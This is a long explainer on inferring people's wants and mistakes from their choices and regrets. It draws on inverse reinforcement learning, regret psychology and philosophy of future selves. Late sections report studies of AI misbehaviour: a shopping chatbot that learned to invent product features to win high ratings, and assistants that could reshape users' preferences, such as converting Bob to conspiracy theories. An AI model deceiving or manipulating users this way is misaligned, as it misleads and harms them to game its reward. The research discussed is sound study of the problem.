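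Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin have looked for mistakes in people's beliefs. Suppose a coin has just landed on tails five times, and someone chooses a bet that pays £10 for heads over one that pays £11 for tails. She seems to believe that heads is due. We can call this a mistake if we assume that she wants the money and doesn't care how she wins it. That assumption is easy to accept for a coin bet, but Ruth may care a great deal about how she earns her living.

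### The cost of a wrong assumption

Some wrong assumptions about rationality do little harm. In the café example, a wrong value of β, which measures how reliably Ruth picks the better café, would change the gaps between the cafés' inferred utilities but not their order. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about a broader class of problems: as long as a person's choices follow the assumed formula, a wrong value for their randomness only rescales the inferred rewards.

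With little data, it may be safer to assume that people are less rational than they are. In the simulations from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), slightly underestimating the expert's rationality generally worked better than overestimating it. This makes sense, because an observer who expects mistakes won't draw a strong conclusion from a single odd choice.

*Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with several kinds of irrationality and tried to infer their rewards. Wrongly assuming that errors were random reduced accuracy much more than the differences between the kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward without noticing another one further away. A program that assumes she considered both will infer that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

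An observer can also be wrong about which options someone had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in a flashy package because she can't judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes her best available option for the worst one and infers nearly the opposite of what she wants.

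The data may also leave out something the person saw. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a doctor's treatment can look like a mistake because the records omit what she noticed at the bedside. They calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make her actions optimal. If a small change is enough, she may have known something missing from the records, but she may also have made a mistake.

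In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) show that, in the worst case, a tiny error in a model of human behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. The café formula shows how this could happen. With a β of 1, someone who picks A over B 99.9% of the time values A 6.9 more than B, and someone who picks A 99.99% of the time values it 9.2 more. As the percentage approaches 100, the inferred gap grows without limit. But Hong and Bhatia also identify reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Under those conditions, psychologists who improve the model will also improve the inference, even if they never perfect the model.

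### A bias that looks like a different world

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers people who choose sensibly based on a distorted experience of outcomes. Suppose a café serves a good lunch 80% of the time, but Ruth is so hard to please that she notices only half of the good ones. Her choices will follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose café serves a good lunch 40% of the time. In simulations of this kind of bias, programs given only people's choices identified who was biased no better than chance. An observer who also knew the actual outcomes could usually identify them.

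Confirmation bias, by contrast, depends on what Ruth expects. If she is convinced that a café is good, she may remember a bad lunch there as a good one and never discover that another café is better. In one simulation, after 1,000 rounds, simulated people with this bias had 17 times the learning regret of those without it. An observer who assumed that learners keep their regret low, as in the auction studies, could easily mistake this bias for a fondness for the café.

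Ruth's sister could test her for confirmation bias by making every lunch at the café bad. Ruth would soon stop going if she were unbiased, but would keep coming back if she were biased. In the simulations, the observer needed 16 rounds to reliably tell the two types apart when it could force people to keep choosing the same option, and 27 when it couldn't. The test may fail for people who are merely hard to please, since a bad lunch seems bad to them too.

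Biechy and colleagues don't recommend trying this on real people, who would find 16 failures in a row infuriating, and they think nobody should be allowed to fabricate results. The test also assumes that people go to the café for the food, but someone who returns after 16 bad lunches may be going to see the waiter.

### The assumption behind the regret probability

The LessWrong proposal does not specify a reward function. Ruth's friend calculates regret probabilities of 0.4 for the start-up and 0.6 for the council, and these are the same for every pair of planner and reward function that fits Ruth's behaviour.

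But he recommends the job with the lower figure because he assumes that Ruth chooses better when she knows the outcome. On the opposite of the sensible account, she pursues her aversions, and better information helps her find the worse job. If she knew everything, she would have a 60% chance of picking the start-up, so on this account there is a 60% chance that the start-up is the worse job for her. Her behaviour is consistent with this account. Only the friend's rule for marking end points excludes it, so the rule is a normative assumption.

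The friend doesn't have to decide how much excitement is worth, or which of Ruth's conversations distorted her judgement. Because he relies on what she would do, he needn't worry that she is being polite about a present. But he faces his own version of hyperregret disorder, because he can't advise a man whose regret probability is 1 for every option.

Engineers make a similar assumption when they let people correct themselves. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people show a robot how to do a task, and the robot looks for features of the task they seem to have overlooked. It then explains what it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. When it infers what people want, it treats the first demonstrations as unreliable evidence about those features. This is sensible if the explanation reminded people of something they cared about, but a mistake if it made them care about something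 they had been right to ignore.

### What would settle the dispute

Observation can settle many disagreements about wants and mistakes. Suppose Ruth's sister thinks Ruth gives in to whoever spoke to her last, while their brother Tom thinks only their father has this effect. They could introduce Ruth to a persuasive museum director and see whether she gives in. We can likewise find out whether a doctor reads the ECG, or how far ahead a person plans.

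We can check whether someone's stated beliefs match her decisions without knowing what she wants. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, did this with language models that made medical decisions. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of having a disease, but treats only half of them. If the treated patients turn out to have the disease more often than the others, the model's decisions must have used information missing from its stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies, though only small ones in the strongest models.

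They still had to restrict the models' possible utility functions, so they assumed that utility could depend on the treatment and on whether the patient had the disease, but not on the patient's notes. Otherwise they could have explained any decision by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the model did after reading each set of notes. This is the fully rational pair from the table of Ruth's possible wants, and it makes every decision correct by definition.

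No observation could distinguish an account of Ruth from its mirror image, because both predict that she would take the same jobs, express the same regrets, and say the same things if someone explained the problem to her. We reject the mirror image because we already share assumptions about what people are like. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people often agree in their judgements of each other's rationality, which would be hard to explain if they didn't share such assumptions. But they also cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. An explanation of Ruth's behaviour that seems like common sense to her sister might therefore seem strange to someone from another culture.

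Observation can't settle whether Ruth's regrets are evidence of what she wants. If her sister and her friend agree to treat them as evidence, they can then investigate whether she would express the same regrets if they phrased the question differently or waited a year to ask it.

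## How reliable judgements made in hindsight are

Suppose Ruth joins a start-up instead of taking a job at the council. The start-up folds, and a month later she says she should have chosen the council. Her regret may be evidence that she has discovered she wants security, but she may also be reacting to bad luck, misremembering what she knew at the time, or trying to sound sensible. Psychologists have studied all of these possibilities, mostly by asking people how they feel and only occasionally by letting them choose again.

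### Bad decisions and bad luck

In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. They asked people to rate decisions such as a surgeon's choice to operate, and told them the odds the surgeon had faced. People rated the same decision more highly when the operation succeeded than when it failed, although the surgeon couldn't have known which would happen.

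If Ruth regrets every decision that turns out badly, most of her regrets could be about good decisions. Suppose she makes 100 decisions, of which 80 are good, and that good decisions turn out badly 30% of the time and bad ones 60% of the time. She will have 36 regrets, and 24 of them will be about good decisions.

In principle, Ruth could avoid this by distinguishing regret from disappointment. According to *Once bitten, twice shy*, a paper on how regret makes people switch choices, regret comes from comparing what happened with what another choice would have brought, and disappointment comes from comparing it with a better result the same choice might have brought. She could be disappointed that the start-up folded without thinking she should have turned it down.

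Outcome bias is less of a problem for the LessWrong proposal, because a regret probability covers every possible outcome. But if Ruth's friend relies on her actual regrets, he sees only the path she lived through.

### Predicting regret

If people expect more regret than they will feel, they may give up money or opportunities to avoid a feeling they would hardly have had.

Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reported evidence in 2004 that people overestimate how much a near miss adds to regret. Students ranked household products by price twice and entered one ranking for a prize. Some predicted how they would feel if the ranking they hadn't entered turned out to be right (a near miss) or if both were wrong (a clear loss). Others received one of these results. The students making predictions expected a near miss to cause more regret, but those who had one reported no more regret than those who had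 clearly lost. Subway passengers made the same mistake about narrowly missing a train.

Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, suspected that the design of Gilbert's study had made the regret easy to get over. The losers had been promised a consolation prize, a Harvard decal worth about $1, and had three minutes to get used to losing before anyone asked how they felt. Fernandez-Duque and Landers ran a similar game with 92 students, a $10 prize and no consolation prize, and asked about regret immediately. The students marked their answers on a 225-millimetre line.

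| Result | Average regret when imagined | Average regret when experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 104 | 146 |
| Clear loss | 69 | 66 |

This time, people who had a near miss felt more regret than others had imagined. They also played a card game more cautiously straight afterwards. After winning a few dollars, they could stop or turn over one more card, which would probably win them another dollar but might lose them everything. Of those who had had a near miss, 78% stopped, compared with 33% of those who had only imagined one.

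These results depend partly on whom the researchers left out. Of the 30 students who had experienced a near miss, they excluded 12 because they thought a game was rigged or doubted that they would be paid. That is reasonable, since someone who thinks the game is rigged has little reason to blame herself. But the other groups lost only three or four students each, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. The 12 excluded students had an average regret of about 95. Including them lowers the average for a real near miss to about 125 and halves the gap between imagined and experienced regret.

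Other studies have also found that people can overestimate or underestimate how much regret they will feel. *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* (Sevdalis and Harvey, 2007) found that when a negotiation unexpectedly failed, people who had made reasonably high offers felt less regret than they had predicted. But students who received better marks than expected felt slightly more regret than they had predicted.

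Fernandez-Duque and Landers review a finding that people underestimate how much they will regret following bad advice and overestimate how much they will regret refusing good advice. Both errors would make Ruth too willing to do what her friend says, which is a reason for him to use choice reversals instead of her forecasts of regret.

### Choosing what to find out

People also choose differently depending on which outcomes they expect to learn. *The use of crying over spilled milk* (Zeelenberg, 1999) describes three experiments in which Zeelenberg and his colleagues offered people two equally attractive gambles, one riskier than the other. Everyone knew they would learn the result of the gamble they chose. Some would also learn the result of the safer gamble whatever they chose, and others would learn the result of the riskier one.

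People who were going to learn the outcome of the safer gamble tended to choose it, which meant they would never find out what they had missed. Those who were going to learn the outcome of the riskier gamble chose that one more often. In one experiment, both groups gave more reasons related to regret than people who expected no extra feedback.

Ruth's sister could easily misread such a choice. If the local paper is bound to report how the start-up does, Ruth might join it mainly to avoid reading about a success she had turned down, and her sister would conclude that Ruth likes risk. If the paper were going to report on the council job instead, Ruth might take that job, and her sister would conclude that she likes security.

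Just asking people to think about regret can change what they do. Zeelenberg cites a study by Itamar Simonson in which shoppers who had thought about how they would regret a wrong decision became more likely to buy an expensive, well-known brand. In another study, people who had considered how they would feel after unsafe sex took fewer risks over the next five months. Richard Larrick and Terry Boles found that anticipated regret made negotiators tougher, which made agreement less likely. So if Ruth's friend begins by asking which job she would regret more, he may change the choice he is trying to understand.

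### How regrets change with time

In a thought experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, two investors each end up $1,200 worse off than they could have been. One switched shares, while the other considered switching and decided against it. When asked who would feel more regret, 92% of people chose the investor who switched.

Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, found the opposite when they asked people about their own lives. They telephoned 60 adults in Syracuse, New York, and 75% said they had more regret about things they hadn't done than about things they had. This might only have meant that there were more things they hadn't done to regret, so they asked another 30 adults, in the Chicago area, to compare their single greatest regret of each kind. Of these, 70% said they had more regret about the thing they hadn't done.

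They then asked 77 students, staff, retired professors and nursing-home residents to describe their biggest regrets. Leaving aside ten regrets about events outside anyone's control, 63% were about failures to act. People mentioned 21 missed educational opportunities but only three bad educational choices. Eleven people regretted not pursuing an interest, and nobody mentioned wasting time on one.

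Gilovich and Medvec suggest that the conflict arises because actions hurt more at first and inactions hurt more in the long run. They found support for this in two experiments on how people expect others to feel and a third on people's own regrets from two periods. A later paper, *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, notes that the pattern also appears when people say what they would do differently with hindsight. The pattern may therefore affect the asked-afterwards test as well as felt regret.

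The friend's advice might then depend on when he imagines asking. If Ruth thinks of joining the start-up as doing something and taking the council job as staying safe, a short horizon will count against the start-up and a long one against the council job, even if nothing about the jobs changes. It is also unclear which choice counts as acting, because accepting one offer means refusing the other. Gilovich and Medvec faced the same problem with people who regretted joining the Navy, and classified each regret by what the person emphasised.

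They also give an example of someone who would choose differently in hindsight but doesn't feel regret. She can see that she should have bought Apple shares in the 1970s without reproaching herself.

### Memory and self-justification

Regret can also distort people's memory of how often they chose badly. Zeelenberg describes an experiment in which people managed a trucking company and sent each delivery to an island by bridge or tunnel. Half the deliveries arrived late, whichever route people picked. After each delay, the experimenter told some people that the other route would have been quicker and told others that it would have been just as bad.

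People who could have avoided delays by taking the other route later overestimated how many there had been, while the others underestimated the number. If Ruth counts her past mistakes from memory, she will probably overcount the ones she could have avoided.

People can even be wrong about which option they chose. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking people to explain their choice. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

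Ruth will remember which job she took, so we shouldn't read too much into an experiment with photographs that people saw for a few seconds. The experiment gives us more reason to distrust her explanations than her choices. If she says after five years that she chose the council for its pension and has never regretted it, she may be inventing a reason that suits the life she has.

### When regret helps

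Despite these problems, regret can help people learn. Zeelenberg and Jane Beattie had people propose how to divide 100 Dutch guilders with another player, who was really a computer program. The program accepted every offer, then revealed how much less it would have accepted. People who had offered 10 guilders too much felt more regret than those who had offered 2 too much, and made lower offers to the next player.

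This was an improvement only if the next player would also accept less. Zeelenberg gives the example of someone who ignores an expert's tip on a horse, sees it win at 50 to 1, and follows the expert's advice from then on. She may choose better horses but lose more money because she bets more often. He concludes that regret is useful when the behaviour it leads to is better than the behaviour it replaces, whether or not the original choice was a mistake.

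The reliability of hindsight judgements also depends on how much people know about the alternatives. In *Learning From ‘What Might Have Been’*, Petrova, Gross and Gerstenberg used a game in which people repeatedly pick fruit from one of three trees. The trees yield ripe fruit 70%, 50% and 20% of the time, but people see only the fruit they pick. When it is rotten, they have to imagine what the other trees would have given them.

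In the researchers' model, the estimated chance of ripe fruit from a tree is

(1 + ripe fruit) ÷ (2 + ripe fruit + rotten fruit),

so every tree starts at 50%. Suppose Ruth's first pick is a rotten fruit from the best tree. Her estimate for that tree falls to 33%. If she feels regret, she also imagines that the other trees would have given her ripe fruit. Counting each imagined fruit as half a real one raises her estimate for both of them to 60%. The worst tree now looks nearly twice as good as the best.

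The same regret does much less harm later. If she has already picked ten fruit from the worst tree and two were ripe, her estimate for it is 25%, and another imagined half-fruit raises it only to 28%. This fits the experiment, in which people performed worse when the researchers asked about regret early in the game than when they asked later or not at all.

A month after joining the council, Ruth knows very little about life at the start-up, so her regret is mostly about a job she has imagined. Asking her about that regret might make her leave a council job she would have come to like.

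People can also reconsider a choice without learning how it turned out. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which principles of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a principle she had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let her change her mind. Many people revised their choices to fit the principle.

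Luck can't explain these revisions because nobody had yet won or lost. They resemble Gilboa's test of whether someone would want to change her decision after seeing the analysis. But some people may have changed an answer only because an experimenter drew attention to it. Consistency also allows many different choices. Ruth, for example, could be perfectly consistent in choosing either job.

### Asking again after the outcome

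The closest test of the LessWrong idea is *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which studied chatbots that help people decide what to buy. Developers often train such chatbots on ratings that users give as soon as the conversation ends. These ratings partly reflect the user's prediction of how the purchase will go, so the chatbot can improve its rating by making her too optimistic.

The paper's solution, hindsight simulation, is to simulate what the customer would buy and whether it would meet her needs, and to ask for feedback only after showing the result. The simulation doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims about the products, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating, even if the simulation is sometimes inaccurate.

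For training, a larger language model played the customers and judged which of two conversations was more satisfactory. The researchers also measured how well each customer actually did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

With one small model, training on immediate feedback raised simulated customers' satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average utility was −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When it was trained on feedback given after simulated outcomes, satisfaction was only 0.41, but utility was 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, which it did less accurately.

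Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a shopping task with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and saw three products whose features were hidden. Participants could ask about the feature and the price, and the chatbot gave replies the researchers had generated in advance. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

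Next, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these returns to measure regret.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
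| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots. Afterwards, satisfaction with the first fell by more than a point, while satisfaction with the second hardly changed. People's initial ratings of the first chatbot did not correlate significantly with how well they had done. Their judgements in hindsight were much better evidence of this than their first impressions.

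This is a strong result for such a simple change, although it comes from five-minute shopping tasks in only ten scenarios. The participants didn't train the chatbots, so the method also relies on the language model judging as people would. In a separate check, the model preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. That is reassuring, but a majority vote doesn't show how many people disagreed.

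The method can also miss regrets that people would have if they knew more. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 and said it was the only suitable option, although another suitable one cost $770. The customer bought the $950 one, which met her requirement. Since she learned only about the product she had bought, she had no reason to complain. Ruth's friend has the same problem if she never hears how the start-up did.

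### How this differs from the regret proposal

A buyer who returns a television comes close to a choice reversal, but she is choosing only between the television and her money back. The told-in-advance test would have her choose again among all three televisions, with full knowledge of each. The test would also include people who bought nothing. In the experiment, these people received no further information, so someone who had turned down the perfect television couldn't regret it.

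The experimenters had also told people what to want, and those wants had no time to change. Ruth's friend has to predict her reaction to five years of her life, rather than to one fact about a television.

Luck played almost no part in the experiment either. The chatbot knew whether the television had 8K resolution, so a buyer who felt misled was usually right. Where luck matters, an honest adviser who recommends a start-up with a 70% chance of thriving will still face an unhappy client 30% of the time.

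Judging advice by its outcome matters less in training than we might expect, because the average of many such judgements can still be right. Suppose clients rate an adviser 5 if the start-up thrives, 1 if it folds, and 3.4 if they take the council job. These ratings match Ruth's original utilities of 100, 0 and 60, on a different scale. With a 70% chance of success, recommending the start-up earns an average rating of 3.8, so a system trained on many such ratings would learn to recommend it. With a 55% chance, the average is 3.2, and the system would learn to recommend the council job. The average rating is therefore a better guide than the friend's count of regrets, which favoured the start-up at 55%.

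This works only if the ratings reflect how much each outcome matters and there are many outcomes to average. Ruth will have only one, so her rating would depend more on her luck than on the advice.

### Which judgements to trust

The best evidence of whether Ruth reasoned badly is a choice that she revises after seeing an inconsistency in it, because the outcome can't influence her. To find out which job she would want if she knew more, it is better to tell her checked facts about both jobs and let her choose again, with something at stake. The regret she feels is weaker evidence, since it can change with time and depends on what she imagines about the other job. Her predictions of regret are weaker still, and we can't simply correct them because they can be too high or too low.

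This ranking is a judgement based on experiments that used different tasks and measured different things. To test it properly, researchers could randomly assign people to three groups and give them a series of gambles with known odds and payoffs. The first group would predict their regret before choosing. The second would report their regret immediately after learning the results and again a year later. The third would be shown any inconsistencies in their choices and could revise those choices before learning any results. Because the researchers would know which gambles were the better bets, they could check whether each kind of judgement followed the quality of the decision or just luck.

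Two more groups would test the LessWrong proposal. Before choosing, one group would learn how every gamble would turn out. The other would choose first, then learn the same facts and have a chance to switch. Ruth can't make her decision a second time without remembering the first, but random assignment makes the two groups comparable on average. Suppose one gamble is going to lose, and 90% of the people who know this in advance avoid it. If only 75% of the other group have avoided it or switched away by the end, the 15-percentage-point difference measures how strongly people stick to a choice they have already made. If there were no difference, Ruth's friend could be more confident that asking people afterwards is a good substitute for telling them in advance.

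## Whether a later self's judgement should decide

Suppose that in five years Ruth says she should have joined the start-up. She remembers tonight perfectly, knows how both jobs turned out and makes full allowance for luck. Her friend still needs a reason to give that judgement priority over the one Ruth makes tonight.

### Why anyone would defer to her

The obvious reason to defer to a later self is that she will know more. Schroeder (2018), in *Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper*, sets out this argument before criticising it. If it is rational to regret a choice only when you believe you ought not to have made it, and you will be better informed later, then your future regrets are better-informed judgements about what you ought to have done.

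In 1986, Peter Railton based a theory of a person's good on a similar idea. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's view clear fluids are good for him. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, proposed in 2004, applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole.

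Railton and Yudkowsky both give the judge better reasoning as well as better information. The LessWrong proposal gives her only better information, so the friend doesn't need a theory of perfect reasoning, but he also has less reason to defer to her. For example, if Ruth panics whenever her father mentions pensions, the informed Ruth will panic too.

We might also listen to the later Ruth because she will have to live with the result. Someone who doesn't care tonight about having toothache next year still seems to have a reason to book a dentist. Derek Parfit thought such cases were a serious problem for philosophers who trace all reasons to desires. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit was partly right, because our future reasons sometimes, though not always, have authority now.

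Schroeder's own answer concerns the stories people tell about their lives. In his example, Dwight has spent eight years building a small company when a large competitor offers to buy it and shelve its product. Dwight would probably be happier and richer after selling. But the sale would always be a major event in his life story, and if it went badly he might never accept that story as his own, so he refuses. On this account, Dwight has a reason to consider his later self's regret even if that self is no wiser.

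### Accurate hindsight, bad advice

Schroeder uses a case from Donald Regan to show that a better-informed judge can be right and still be a poor guide. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, but you don't know which, and water is rising. If you block the shaft they are in, all ten live; if you block the other, all ten drown; and if you block neither, one drowns.

You should obviously block neither shaft. But once you learn where the miners were, you will correctly judge that blocking their shaft would have been better. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, the probability of regret is 1 for blocking neither and 0.5 for blocking either one. A friend who minimised that probability would tell you to block one, which saves five miners on average, whereas blocking neither saves nine. Schroeder concludes that what we ought to do depends on what we know when we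 act, so we can't simply adopt the judgement of someone who will know more.

*When Should we Regret?* (McQueen, 2017) extends this from information to values. McQueen's character Kim is a 48-year-old investment banker who now finds her work meaningless and wishes she had gone into environmental activism at 18. But she wanted to study economics then, and she enjoyed finance at 25. McQueen argues that she shouldn't regret her choices, because they were justified by the values and information she had. Another character, Joe, wanted to study music but took physics to please his parents. He has good reason for regret, because he was acting against his own values at the time.

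This may be too generous to people whose old values were bad. *The 'constitutive thought' of regret*, a paper on what people think when they regret something, asks how you would feel if someone who had badly injured you said he didn't regret it because he was now a different person. Becoming a better person ought to deepen his regret. That seems right, but we let the reformed man condemn his former self because we think his new values are better. Kim's new values may not be better than the old ones, and McQueen's argument is strongest if they are merely different.

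### A judge for every life

In 1994 David Sobel objected that nobody could be as well informed as Railton's adviser. To compare all the lives open to Ruth, an adviser would have to know what it is like to live each one. Sobel gives the example of an Amish woman who doesn't know what other lives are available to her. An adviser who remembers a hundred other lives can't also know what it is like never to have heard of them. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that people need particular traits to appreciate particular lives, and no one could have all these traits at once.

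An adviser could perhaps live the lives one at a time, forgetting each before starting the next. But she would eventually have to remember them all to compare them, and the problem would return.

The asked-afterwards test, in which the friend imagines putting the later Ruth back in tonight's situation, avoids this problem by using a judge who has lived only one life. After five years at the council, Ruth is a possible judge but hardly an impartial one, because she knows the council job from experience and the start-up only from the news.

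We could instead let a committee of Ruths, one from each possible life, vote. With three lives, the majority's preferences might form a cycle, as Ruth's did among the three firms. We would also have to decide how many votes each Ruth gets.

### Choices that create their own approval

A later self may approve of a choice only because the choice made her who she is. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with cases where this doesn't seem to matter. If you are choosing between a well-paid job with eighty-hour weeks and a lower-paid one that leaves time for your family, it seems sensible to take the lower-paid one because you'll be glad you did.

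Harman then describes parents deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they refuse, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult, with interests and friendships shaped partly by his deafness. They will love him as he is and won't wish he had become someone else, so they'll be glad they refused. But if they choose the implant, they will love the child who results and be glad of that choice too. The same reasoning supports both options. A fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby can likewise predict that she would love it and be glad she had it, although Harman thinks she should wait.

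Such reasoning seems to rest on a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. If you reasonably expect that you will later have a reasonable preference for something, and that you'll be no worse placed to judge by then, you should prefer it now. These conditions exclude approval that comes from misleading evidence, or from a drug that makes people happy with terrible choices, but not the parents' approval, because there is nothing unreasonable about loving your child as he is. However, the love that will justify their later preference doesn't exist when they make the decision.

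One reply is to compare how the person would feel after each option. This is useful evidence if you would be glad of the modest job and sorry about the well-paid one, but it doesn't help you choose if you would be glad either way. In the parents' case, the asked-afterwards test would give both options a regret probability of 0. The told-in-advance test, in which the friend gives tonight's Ruth the later facts, could distinguish between them, but only by returning the decision to the people who found it difficult.

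L. A. Paul (2014) argues that people may not be able to use facts about how their later selves would judge a choice. In one of her examples, you could become a vampire, and all your friends who have done so say that they love it and that you can't understand what it's like until you try. Because becoming a vampire would change what you care about, you can't tell whether their enthusiasm is a reason for you to join them. Having a child is a more common example. McQueen infers that you shouldn't worry about regretting such choices, since you can't know how you will feel. That goes too far, because you could find out how often people like you have regretted the same choice. Paul suggests asking whether you want to discover who you would become.

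The friend's imagined computer removes some of this ignorance, since it can simulate the person Ruth would become. He would still have to decide how much that person's opinion matters. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that we take a weighted average of the utilities of our past, present and future selves. Suppose tonight's Ruth values the start-up at 40 and the council at 60. After five years at the start-up she would value that life at 90, while after five years at the council she would value that one at 70. If tonight's Ruth has a weight of w and the later one has the rest, the two jobs score

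start-up: 40w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 50w,

council: 60w + 70(1 − w) = 70 − 10w.

The start-up scores higher if w is less than a half, and the council scores higher if w is more. These sums also assume that we can measure both Ruths' utilities in the same units, which is as hard as comparing Ruth's utility with her neighbour's.

### Three ways to reduce regret without helping

If we let a later self decide, an adviser can succeed by changing her instead of improving her life.

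Ruth's friend could make her less reflective by sending her on a course that trains people never to reconsider anything. Afterwards she will stand by whatever she has done, so the asked-afterwards test permits sending her. The told-in-advance test offers some protection, because it uses Ruth as she is tonight, and she would still change her mind if she knew the start-up would fold. But both tests would pass every choice she made after the course. A longer horizon wouldn't help, because she would still have no regrets. Her consent would help if he asked for it before the course, when she could still see what was wrong with it. She might sensibly agree to a milder course that stopped her agonising over small choices such as what to have for lunch.

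He could change what she values. If he spends five years persuading her that only security matters, she will be glad she took the council job. The asked-afterwards test permits this too. The told-in-advance test doesn't, if Ruth would still choose the start-up tonight knowing that she would later be content with the council job. But if he describes that contentment so vividly that he changes her values tonight, the plan passes both tests. Looking further ahead helps only if the persuasion wears off. Otherwise it gives him more time to persuade her. Requiring her consent tonight would stop him if she objected, but it would also stop changes that would be good for her, such as losing a prejudice she is now proud of.

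Finally, he could choose an outcome after which she can't express regret. Suppose the museum offers Ruth a place on an expedition from which nobody returns. If the friend counts silence as approval, the asked-afterwards test gives the expedition a regret probability of 0. The told-in-advance test rejects it, since Ruth would refuse if she knew. A longer horizon makes the asked-afterwards test worse, because in a hundred years Ruth will be dead whichever job she takes. Requiring the earlier self's consent is a good safeguard here, because it rules out the expedition but still allows a dying patient to decline another round of treatment.

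Schroeder describes a less drastic case. Crystal, a doctor, is ranking hospitals for a training post, and a computer will match her with one. Her third choice is the most famous, and she expects to regret turning it down if things go badly elsewhere. So she ranks it first and hopes it rejects her, because then she would know she could never have gone there. Schroeder finds this intelligible, given how much people care about their life stories, but Crystal is risking a job she likes less to avoid later thinking that she could have gone to the famous hospital.

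### Software that changes its users

Designers of AI systems face the same problem when their products influence their users. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later she asks it to ignore that and order a burger. If its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that is easier than improving her diet. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

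They represent a person's state of mind by θ, which can change from one moment to the next and which the system can influence. R_θ(s, a, s′) is how someone in state of mind θ would score the system's action a when it turns situation s into situation s′. The system tries to maximise the expected value of

sum over times t of R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

and its designers have to choose which θ does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options.

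| Name | Whose preferences count | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | She can't change her mind, and may end up miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each moment without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on those preferences, and may still influence her |
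| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system mustn't alter how they develop | There may be little or nothing it can do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | It is less capable, and can still influence her |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has judged correct | Someone has to make that judgement |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

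Coherent extrapolated volition is an example of privileged reward. Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a system to act only if every version of the person would find the results at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that meet this condition, it selects one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off.

The main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he became a believer. The first showing scores −100 because he hates it. It also converts him, so each later showing scores 100. Under real-time reward, converting him is worthwhile if there are at least three showings. Under final reward, one showing is enough, because the converted Bob approves of it afterwards. Initial reward protects Bob if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, the system will keep him one.

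Giving priority to the initial self can even be bad for someone who wants to change. In an example adapted from Parfit, another character, Derek, has always wanted to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. If he became one, he would hate it. Under initial reward, the system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

The LessWrong proposal gives Derek no way to choose either. If he becomes a poet, his later self would undo it. If he doesn't, both his present and later selves would choose poetry. Each option therefore has a regret probability of 1, which under the proposal would be a sign of utter irrationality. But Derek's wants needn't conflict at any one time, because they change when he gets what he wanted.

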